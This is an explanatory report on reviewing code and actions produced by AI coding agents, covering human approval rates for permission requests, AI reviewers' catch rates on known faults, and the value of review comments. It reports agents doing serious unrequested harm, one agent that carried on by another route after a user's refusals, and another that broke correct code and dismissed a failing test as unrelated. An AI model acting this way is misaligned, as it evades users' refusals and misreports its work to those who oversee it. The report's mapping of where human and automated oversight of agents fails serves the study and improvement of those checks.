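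The two companies' results are compatible. Meta's software chose a suitable reviewer and made that person responsible, so it may have combined the benefits of both arrangements. An action reviewer has no bystander problem, because a program sends it every action that needs a check. The problem could return if a person and a model share the job and the person assumes the model will catch everything.

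### Mostly maintainability

Most of the defects that reviewers find make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the software visibly does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industry reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, and found that 75% were of this kind. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes resulting from reviews in two projects.

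The Lucent trial of team sizes fits this pattern, with 23% of the recorded issues that needed a change concerning how the program worked. The similar results from such different settings make the split a fairly convincing description of what reviews produce.

The split is not evidence that reviews fail. Programmers usually test their code before asking for a review, which removes many of the visible bugs first. Testing can't reveal that code is hard to maintain, and Mäntylä and Lassenius suggest that review may be most valuable for software with a long life. The split also doesn't show what share of each kind of defect reviewers catch, because it leaves out the defects they missed.

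The split also fits the gap at Microsoft between the defects people expected reviews to find and what reviews produced. Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Much of the benefit came from sharing knowledge, keeping the team aware of each other's work and suggesting other solutions. According to McIntosh and colleagues, Microsoft's developers complained that reviews often dealt with small logic errors and neglected deeper design questions.

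The main obstacle in that study was understanding the change, which may explain the complaint. To judge a design, a reviewer has to know what the change is for and how it affects the rest of the program, whereas a small logic error may be visible in a few lines. Developers had many ways of getting the information they needed, but their review tools supported few of them.

### Comments by AI agents and by people

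AI reviewers comment on a narrower range of things than human reviewers do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of the conversations. The researchers had a language model sort the first comment in each one into the categories from the Microsoft study, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 383.

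More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. About half of people's comments suggested improvements. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author was removing something. Another 4 to 6% passed on knowledge about the project.

Some comments include replacement code that the author can apply directly. Authors adopted these suggestions far more often when they came from people.

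| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions that concerned defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of those adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Adopted suggestions that concerned defects | about 330 | about 5,500 |

The AI agents look much better in the last row, which is calculated from the two above it, than in the adoption rate. They were wrong or ignored more often, but they contributed many more defect fixes that authors accepted. The comparison is unfair to people, who may describe a defect and leave the author to write the fix.

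A rejected suggestion wasn't necessarily wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 29% of cases, but in another 24% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI agent had probably found a real problem. At least 85% of the conversations that AI agents started got no reply, and the reasons are unknown.

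Cursor, one of the AI reviewers, used 99% of its comments to point out defects, compared with 40% for AI agents overall. The narrow range of AI comments may therefore partly reflect what companies built their reviewers to do. These records also don't include the newest models.

### Useful comments and rare disasters

Adoption rates and comment counts are very weak evidence of whether a reviewer would stop a rare, serious mistake. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 changes, 10 of which would delete customers' data. Both leave 4,000 useful comments on other matters, but the first catches 9 of the 10 dangerous changes and the second catches 2.

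| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful comments in total | 4,009 | 4,002 |
| Catch rate for dangerous changes | 90% | 20% |

A manager who sees only the first row would consider the reviewers equally good. Conversely, a reviewer who almost never comments may be excellent at catching dangerous mistakes that others missed. A company that wants an AI reviewer to prevent disasters therefore has to test it on disasters, most simply by planting some, rather than rely on how many developers like its comments.

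An automated gate also doesn't replace the knowledge that people gain by reviewing each other's code. Mozilla's developers value group requests partly because they give newer colleagues a chance to learn, and without them the same few experts would get most of the reviews. At Sony Mobile, 23 of the 25 senior engineers agreed that code from outside the company takes more time and effort to understand and repair. One explained that they could talk to the people who wrote internal code. If an AI reviewer approves most of a team's changes, fewer people will have read the code, and the team may struggle to judge the difficult cases that the model refers to them.

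## How well people check the actions and plans of AI agents

Code review records rarely show what reviewers missed. The best count of what reviewers miss when checking AI agents comes from an experiment in which Anthropic planted a dangerous command among a coding agent's permission requests. People blocked 13.6% of the planted commands, and the company's action reviewer blocked 89%. Yet developers in 2026 surveys say they check AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones.

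### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired the 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about permission requests. The planted command was only text on the screen and never ran.

Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, which is enough to work out the full table.

| | Action reviewer blocked | Action reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
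| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the action reviewer, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The action reviewer alone blocked 89.0%, so the person's check added only about 0.6 percentage points. People blocked 15% of the commands that the action reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

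The testers blocked about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's block rate stayed flat. The testers' later rate is close to the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work. The two groups differ, but the similarity suggests that late in a session, most testers' answers hardly depended on the content of the request.

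Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since each saw only one planted command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. People who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start, or may have had tasks that produced more routine requests.

### What could bias the result

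Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to explain why it was making the action reviewer the default. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't check whether the reviewer handles commands like these especially well. The article also omits the number of harmless requests the reviewer blocked in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

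These objections mostly concern the 89%. The low human figure is harder to dismiss, because obvious commands should have made the task easy for people. Neither chance nor a slightly favourable choice of commands could explain a lead of 800 to 6.

The test environment is a bigger problem for the human figure, because some testers may have thought a destructive command could do no harm there. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers working on code they care about might therefore block more than 13.6%.

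On the other hand, real requests are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A person who reads only the request can't tell whether it is safe. Less obvious dangers should also lower the model's score. Anthropic's action reviewer missed 17% of real cases of overstepping in an earlier test.

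People did much better in a smaller experiment under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

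The interface described each action in plain language, there were only 18 requests, and bad ones were common. Any of these differences could explain the higher catch rate. The actions also varied in how objectionable they were. Only 21% of this group allowed a public post saying the user was travelling, but 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people may have approved the call because they welcomed it, so not every "miss" in this experiment was a mistake.

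### The requests that users never see

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026. The rise could mean that people became less careful, or that better agents make fewer requests worth refusing. The rate covers only the requests that users still see.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking for permission. Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command to an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent almost as much freedom because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

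Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. People must therefore look at a much smaller share of agent actions than the number of approvals suggests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

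In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the assistant asked about. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the person, so it protects them only if they read the request.

### Why rejecting a plan isn't the same as finding a fault

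The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many faulty plans users catch. Users can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, forgot to mention a requirement or have changed their minds. Rejecting a plan is also a convenient way to keep discussing it before work starts.

The share of plans a user rejects doesn't show how many faulty ones they catch. Suppose 10% of plans are faulty. A user who approves every faulty plan and rejects 43% of the sound ones will reject 39% overall. A user who rejects every faulty plan and 32% of the sound ones will also reject 39% overall. To tell these two users apart, someone would have to plant faults in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

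Plans probably get more attention partly because they are easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what approval tools show their users. Plans and previews of file edits give the most information, while most permission requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Plans also tend to arrive at a natural pause, whereas permission requests interrupt the work.

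Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an agent from trying another way, either. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Users may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and a "deny" button doesn't distinguish between them.

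### Harmful actions in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the action reviewer.

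These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each kind involve serious harm and are flagged.

| | Manual approval | Action reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

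The two methods are equally safe in this example, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions that use the second method. That could happen if, for instance, an action the reviewer blocks still makes a session look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

Users also choose how to approve actions, and may choose based on the danger. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake could cause serious harm. The bias could also go the other way, because sessions with an action reviewer tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

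### Rare dangers and repeated requests

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which participants look for a target in a picture, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the effect also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, and training doesn't remove it.

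Researchers have proposed several causes. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that when targets are rare, people may demand stronger evidence before they report one, or give up the search too soon. They may also start pressing the "absent" button out of habit. Giving up early and pressing a button out of habit both resemble what people seem to do with permission requests. Demanding stronger evidence fits less well, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them.

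The rarity of dangerous requests can also help explain the decline during a session. A tester can't know at the fifth request how rare dangerous ones are, but after 50 harmless requests, they have learned to expect another harmless one. Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watch for occasional signals, have long found that people tend to miss more signals the longer they watch. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of testers' learned expectations from the effects of tiredness or habituation, in which people stop noticing a message because they have seen it so often.

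Visual search is an imperfect model, though, because a target in a picture can be hard to see, whereas a permission request puts the command in front of the reader. Testers still missed 86% of the planted commands, far more than the 30% in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. The agent can't continue until the person answers, which gives people a reason to answer without reading the request, and some testers probably did. One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

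Yan's experiment partly tests the rarity explanation. For a second group of 44 people, a model approved 8 harmless actions itself and sent them the other 10, including all 7 that were out of bounds. Out-of-bounds actions therefore made up 70% of the requests this group saw, compared with 39% for the group that reviewed all 18 actions. The second group blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, so the higher share didn't make them noticeably stricter. But these actions were common in both groups, and rarity might have an effect only at much lower rates.

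Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped people find rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It gave people occasional bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told them whether their answers were right. A company could try something similar by planting mock dangerous requests and telling users when they approve one. But the extra requests would take time and might annoy users into switching the checks off.

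### What developers say about checking AI's work

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they take extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But they can do this only if they notice what kind of request it is, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions about permissions.

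People report even more caution in surveys about finished code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, using matching questions about changes written by people and those written mainly by AI.

| | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19% | 44% |
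| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |

Overall, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. Asking for the two answers side by side may have encouraged people to report a difference, though each question let them say there was none. A second paper by the same researchers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), seems to draw on the same 239 people, so it isn't independent support.

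Developers who distrust AI-generated code don't always check it. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 report. While 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% said they always verify it before adding it to a project.

Experiments also suggest that people's behaviour changes less than their answers imply. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated, spending an extra 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage.

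Many participants also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as in unlabelled code, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. The extra time may still have helped participants find faults, which the study didn't measure. They may also have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt, which the label displayed.

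*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured mistakes in an experiment where 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested edit labeled as human or AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions. People accepted wrong edits more often when the code was complex, whichever label the edit had.

The strictness that developers report also doesn't help when nobody reviews a change. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged changes written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Its counts imply that, among developers in the top half for code ownership, about 61% of merged changes written with AI had no outside review or comment, compared with about 15% of those written without it. But the two kinds of change may come from different projects, and some projects may have nobody else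 available to review.

Another set of GitHub records suggests that a few people account for much of the difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. The share of changes that another person reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when changes were weighted by contributor. Reviewers may therefore be no more lenient with an individual AI-written change than with a human one, while a few people with many agents submit far more changes than their colleagues can read.

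## Tests of AI code reviewers on changes with known faults

If people can't read all the changes that AI agents write, a second model can review them before they are merged. How much this helps depends on the model's catch rate, which researchers can measure on changes with known faults. In the most detailed recent test, three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models let through at least 45% of the faulty changes at every effort setting. However, the faults were hard to find, and some may not have been real faults.

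### Ninety changes that passed the usual tests

For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 changes that AI agents had written to solve reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to judge whether a change solves a problem. All 90 changes passed those tests, but many failed stricter tests that other researchers had derived from the Django developers' official fixes. The final count was 55 faulty changes and 35 sound ones.

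The sample leaves out every fault that the ordinary tests catch, so the results don't show what share of all faults the models would miss. The results are more relevant to a team that already runs tests and wants to know what an AI reviewer would add.

The reviewer received the problem report and the project's code with the change applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it couldn't search the internet. The researchers prompted it to reject a change only if the change failed to meet the requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed the same 90 changes three times, once each at low, medium and high effort. The researchers set the effort level, whereas people chose their own pace in the records on human review speed.

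| Model | Effort | Miss rate (55 faulty changes) | False alarm rate (35 sound changes) | Reviews with no thinking (of 90) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 67% | 6% | 18 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 47% | 6% | 1 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 45% | 6% | 0 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 65% | 6% | 5 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 60% | 9% | 4 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 49% | 9% | 0 | 4.7 cents |
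| Haiku | Low | 78% | 6% | 0 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 51% | 11% | 0 | 0.8 cents |

Opus, the strongest of the three models, caught 13 faulty changes at high effort that it had missed at low effort, and missed only one that it had caught at low effort. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The researchers had published their plan for Opus before the reviews began, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory. Haiku also improved clearly with effort, while Sonnet's gain fell just short of the study's threshold.

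Opus caught 11 more faulty changes at medium effort than at low, at a cost of $0.41 for each extra catch. At high effort it caught only one more, for $2.30. That is still little to pay for finding a bug, so the levelling off matters mainly because it suggests that more effort won't remove most of the remaining misses. However, the study tested only three of the model's five effort levels and can't rule out gains at higher ones. The smaller models kept improving from medium to high effort, with Sonnet catching six more faulty changes and Haiku seven more.

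Even at a good setting, an AI reviewer improves the accepted code only modestly. The stricter tests reject about 17% of the AI-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests. If Opus reviewed changes like these at medium effort, about 9% of those it accepted would still be faulty, and high effort would barely lower that figure.

### Approvals with no thinking

At low effort, Opus gave a verdict on 18 changes without any thinking, and it approved all of them. The model didn't skip thinking at random, although the approvals look like the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. Twelve of the 18 changes (67%) were sound, compared with 39% of the whole sample. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model at lower effort can skip thinking on problems it judges simple.

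These quick approvals explain only 6 of the 37 faulty changes that Opus missed at low effort. It approved the other 31 after thinking about them. A reviewer that approves without checking never raises a false alarm, so Shen and colleagues suspect that the 6% false alarm rate at low effort overstates how well the model checked. An operator could send any approval that involved no thinking back for a second review at higher effort.

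### Were the faulty changes really faulty?

The stricter tests come from the official fix, so they can check for behavior that was not in the problem report. Suppose a user reports that a form crashes when the date is empty. The official fix stops the crash and also makes the form accept dates with extra spaces, and a strict test checks the spaces. A change that only stops the crash will fail that test, but a reviewer that approves it has arguably done its job, because the change fixes everything in the report.

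The researchers had Opus judge whether each problem report required the behaviour that the failing test checked.

| Does the report require the tested behaviour? | Faulty changes | Missed by Opus at low effort | Missed at medium | Missed at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| No test fails, but the researchers found a fault | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

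Without the 32 doubtful changes, Opus missed 57% at low effort, 39% at medium and 35% at high. The pattern is similar, but only 23 changes remain, and the benefit of high effort no longer meets the study's threshold for any of the three models. The true miss rate at high effort is therefore probably below 45%, though how far below is unknown. The same model that did the reviewing also judged which changes were doubtful, after the researchers knew the overall Opus results, and no person checked its judgements.

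Models often noticed the defect but still approved the change. Across all models and settings, they approved faulty changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that the strict test checks. Opus at high effort described this defect in 36 of the 55 faulty changes, but approved 14 of those 36. Those approvals may have been right if the report didn't require the behaviour that the test checks.

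The hard part was working out what the person wanted, as it was in many of the misses by Anthropic's action reviewer. More thinking can't fully solve this if the person never wrote down what they wanted. A more detailed problem report might help more, and so might having someone read the comments on approved changes.

### Remembering the official fix

All the Django problems date from before 2024, so Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. When the researchers gave it only the text of each report, it reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 problems. (They counted only lines that didn't already appear in the report.)

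Knowing the right answer should make it easier to spot a wrong one, but Opus did worse on the problems it remembered best.

| Opus miss rate | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix fully remembered (28 faulty changes) | 79% | 64% | 57% |
| Fix partly remembered (26 faulty changes) | 54% | 27% | 31% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a change with the fix it remembers and accept anything similar, rather than check whether the change works. The evidence for this is weak, because the remembered problems may have been harder to review for other reasons, and 9 of the 67 problems changed groups when the researchers repeated the memory test. Still, the results are a poor guide to private code, where the model has no fix to remember. Its catch rate there could be higher for that reason, or lower because it knows less about the project.

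The researchers also have a commercial interest. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has a model review every change before it leaves the programmer's machine, and Zhang belongs to the same organisation. But finding that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote such a tool, and most of the data are public. A bigger concern is that the researchers changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were in. Under the original labels, Opus missed 72% at low effort and 55% at both medium and high, so the levelling off doesn't depend on the corrections.

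### When a comment is worth making

The Django experiment counted only verdicts, but most AI code reviewers write comments, which programmers must take time to check. OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate from its own code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. In their 2025 account, Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. *CR-Bench*, a benchmark for review agents, also reports that they can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding.

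OpenAI wants its reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F

Here S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of having a person check the comment, and F is the harm that a false alarm does. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, the value is positive when

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm. If the bug would take five hours to fix later, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is at least 9% sure it is right. If the comment concerns a typo that would waste five minutes of someone's time, the formula gives a threshold of 120%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about spelling mistakes in a personal research notebook.

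If a mistake would destroy data worth 1,000 hours of work, the formula implies that the reviewer should report it even with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. A reviewer that reports only problems it is fairly sure of may therefore work well for everyday bugs but guard poorly against rare catastrophes. Teams can adjust how much OpenAI's reviewer reports by instructing it to flag only critical problems or as many problems as it can. When OpenAI uses checks to train models, it prefers oversensitive ones, since no programmer has to read the false alarms.

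### Access to the whole project

Many earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI had people judge AI reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changes, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code. Special training improved its results further.

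Both rates rarely improve together, because making a reviewer stricter or more lenient normally improves one and worsens the other. More information can improve both. For example, a reviewer that sees a suspicious call to `columnMoved` can look up the function's definition and check whether the call passes the values in the wrong order. OpenAI added the two abilities at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

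OpenAI also varied how much reasoning its reviewer could do, testing it on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms, whereas more effort in the Django experiment mainly reduced misses.

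The choice of faults may explain the difference. A set of tests had missed all the Django faults. OpenAI's set contains only problems that a model had already found once, so it leaves out the faults that models find hardest. OpenAI's results are therefore a poor guide to how much extra thinking helps with hard faults.

The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and reducing its thinking lowered its performance more on Codex's code. A team that uses a low effort setting to save money may therefore lose the most review quality on AI-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues think the AI-written code may be harder to check. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so it could miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing. Tests with a second reviewer can address this possibility more directly.

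The difference appears smaller in daily use. Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But these figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they can't show whether it misses more faults in Codex's code.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

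Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking a model to explain its judgment can make it reject correct code, though many people expect it to make the model more careful. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked whether each solution met the requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected version if the answer was no.

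The table shows how often the models rejected correct code in MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks.

| False alarm rate | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 61% | 48% | 74% |

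Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and GPT-4o had the largest increase. On these tasks, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 misses but added 267 false alarms. The effect was much smaller for Claude and Gemini, and asking Mistral for an explanation alone reduced its false alarms.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation probably didn't affect the verdict. More likely, the request to explain and repair a fault implied that there was one. The instruction to look for security problems may have affected human reviewers in a similar way.

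When the models wrongly rejected code and explained why, they claimed a logic error in 48% of the explanations, often without giving an input that would reveal it. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. They rarely complained about style or speed.

These results may not apply to current reviewers. The models are older, the tasks were short, and a reviewer that can run code can test its suspicions before rejecting a change. In the Django experiment, 216 of 232 rejections included a specific input with its result, or a command the model had run. Only 1 of the 27 false alarms clearly described a defect that didn't exist, while 18 described a real defect that the official fix had too. Running code is a plausible reason for the different results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

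### When an agent acts on the review

An unnecessary comment can do more harm if another agent automatically acts on it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and a third responded to the review. Of 15 original changes that passed all their tests, the reviewer raised issues with 8. It asked for more tests in six of these and pointed out real problems or possible edge cases in the other two.

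In one of the 15 cases, the third agent broke the code. The original change had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer had only asked for more tests. The agent added them but also rewrote the rounding. This made an existing test fail, but the agent decided that the failure was unrelated to its work.

Longer comments led to larger edits. The weaker of two models changed 46 lines on average when it was given full review comments, compared with 19 when it was given only a summary. The stronger model changed 11 lines with full comments and 9 with a summary. Telling the agent that it could skip a fix it wasn't confident about prevented the worst damage. The test was small, and reviewing made no significant difference to the average score. But it shows that the harm from a false alarm, which is a term in OpenAI's formula, depends on who reads the comment, because an agent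 told to fix everything may act on a bad suggestion that a programmer could ignore.

### Faults that people had already found

Two benchmarks, both called ReviewBench, use real changes instead of artificial bugs. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026), from the software company LangChain, describes one with 64 problems that trusted reviewers had found in the company's own code. The best AI reviewers found about 30% of them.

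Many of the problems were hard to see in the changed lines alone. One database query deleted an item by its number without checking which customer owned it. To catch this, the reviewer had to notice that the rest of the project always makes that check. Another change moved a feature to new code and lost a filter, which the reviewer could see only by comparing the old and new versions.

A better prompt helped one model, Luna, which had tended to report a few findings and stop. The prompt told it to identify what the change altered, trace which other code depended on that, and check its findings against the tests and related code. On 20 of the tasks, Luna then outscored two models that had used the original setup. Luna also ran at high effort, so the prompt may not be the only reason. Still, telling a model how to search may be more useful than asking it to justify its verdict, much as reviewers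 of requirements documents did better with a procedure than with a list of questions.

The 30% figure may understate how well AI reviewers perform, because the benchmark contains only problems that human reviewers caught. The human reviewers therefore score 100% by design, and an AI reviewer's catch rate doesn't rise when it finds a serious fault that they overlooked. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier benchmarks, whose lists of faults came from incomplete and unreliable review comments.

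*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's benchmark of the same name, which draws its known faults from several sources and uses changes chosen to represent ordinary changes on GitHub. GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, seems to catch well over half of critical bugs. A Korean news article, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), puts its catch rate on a $3 budget at 61.3%, or 66.2% with a mix of models. These rates are about twice the best result on LangChain's benchmark, but the two benchmarks use different faults, so the gap doesn't show that Copilot is twice as good.

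### Long changes and late files

People catch fewer faults in large changes, and they can miss a fault because its file comes last. Little is known about whether AI reviewers do the same, because there are very few published measurements. Shen and colleagues found that the change under review explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the model and effort setting explained 5%. Length could be one reason some changes were harder, but they didn't examine it. Neither OpenAI nor LangChain reports catch rates by length or position.

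The evidence on context is somewhat better, but it doesn't support simply showing a model more text. OpenAI's reviewer did better when it could consult the whole project, but Anthropic's action reviewer sometimes did worse with extra material. One difference is that OpenAI's reviewer could choose what to read, while Anthropic's received the extra material whether or not it was useful.

The missing experiments would be easier to run on models than on people. Researchers could take a change with a known fault, add more and more correct edits around it, and see whether the catch rate falls. They could also move the faulty file from first to last. The same model can review every version if it starts each review without a record of earlier ones, whereas a person who has seen the fault once can't review the change afresh. The researchers would also need to record how much reasoning the model does.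 If it does about the same amount of checking on a long change as on a short one, it will check each line less, and a lower catch rate might then call for a higher effort setting rather than smaller changes. The experiments would be affordable, since the 810 reviews in the Django experiment cost about $33.

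## Tests of whether a second AI reviewer catches what the first missed

Even at its best setting, Opus approved 45% of the faulty changes in the Django experiment. Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first missed. Extra human reviewers don't always help, since teams of four at Lucent found no more faults than pairs. Human reviewers at least have different training and experience, whereas two AI reviewers may be copies of one model, which may also have written the code.

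### The arithmetic of joint misses

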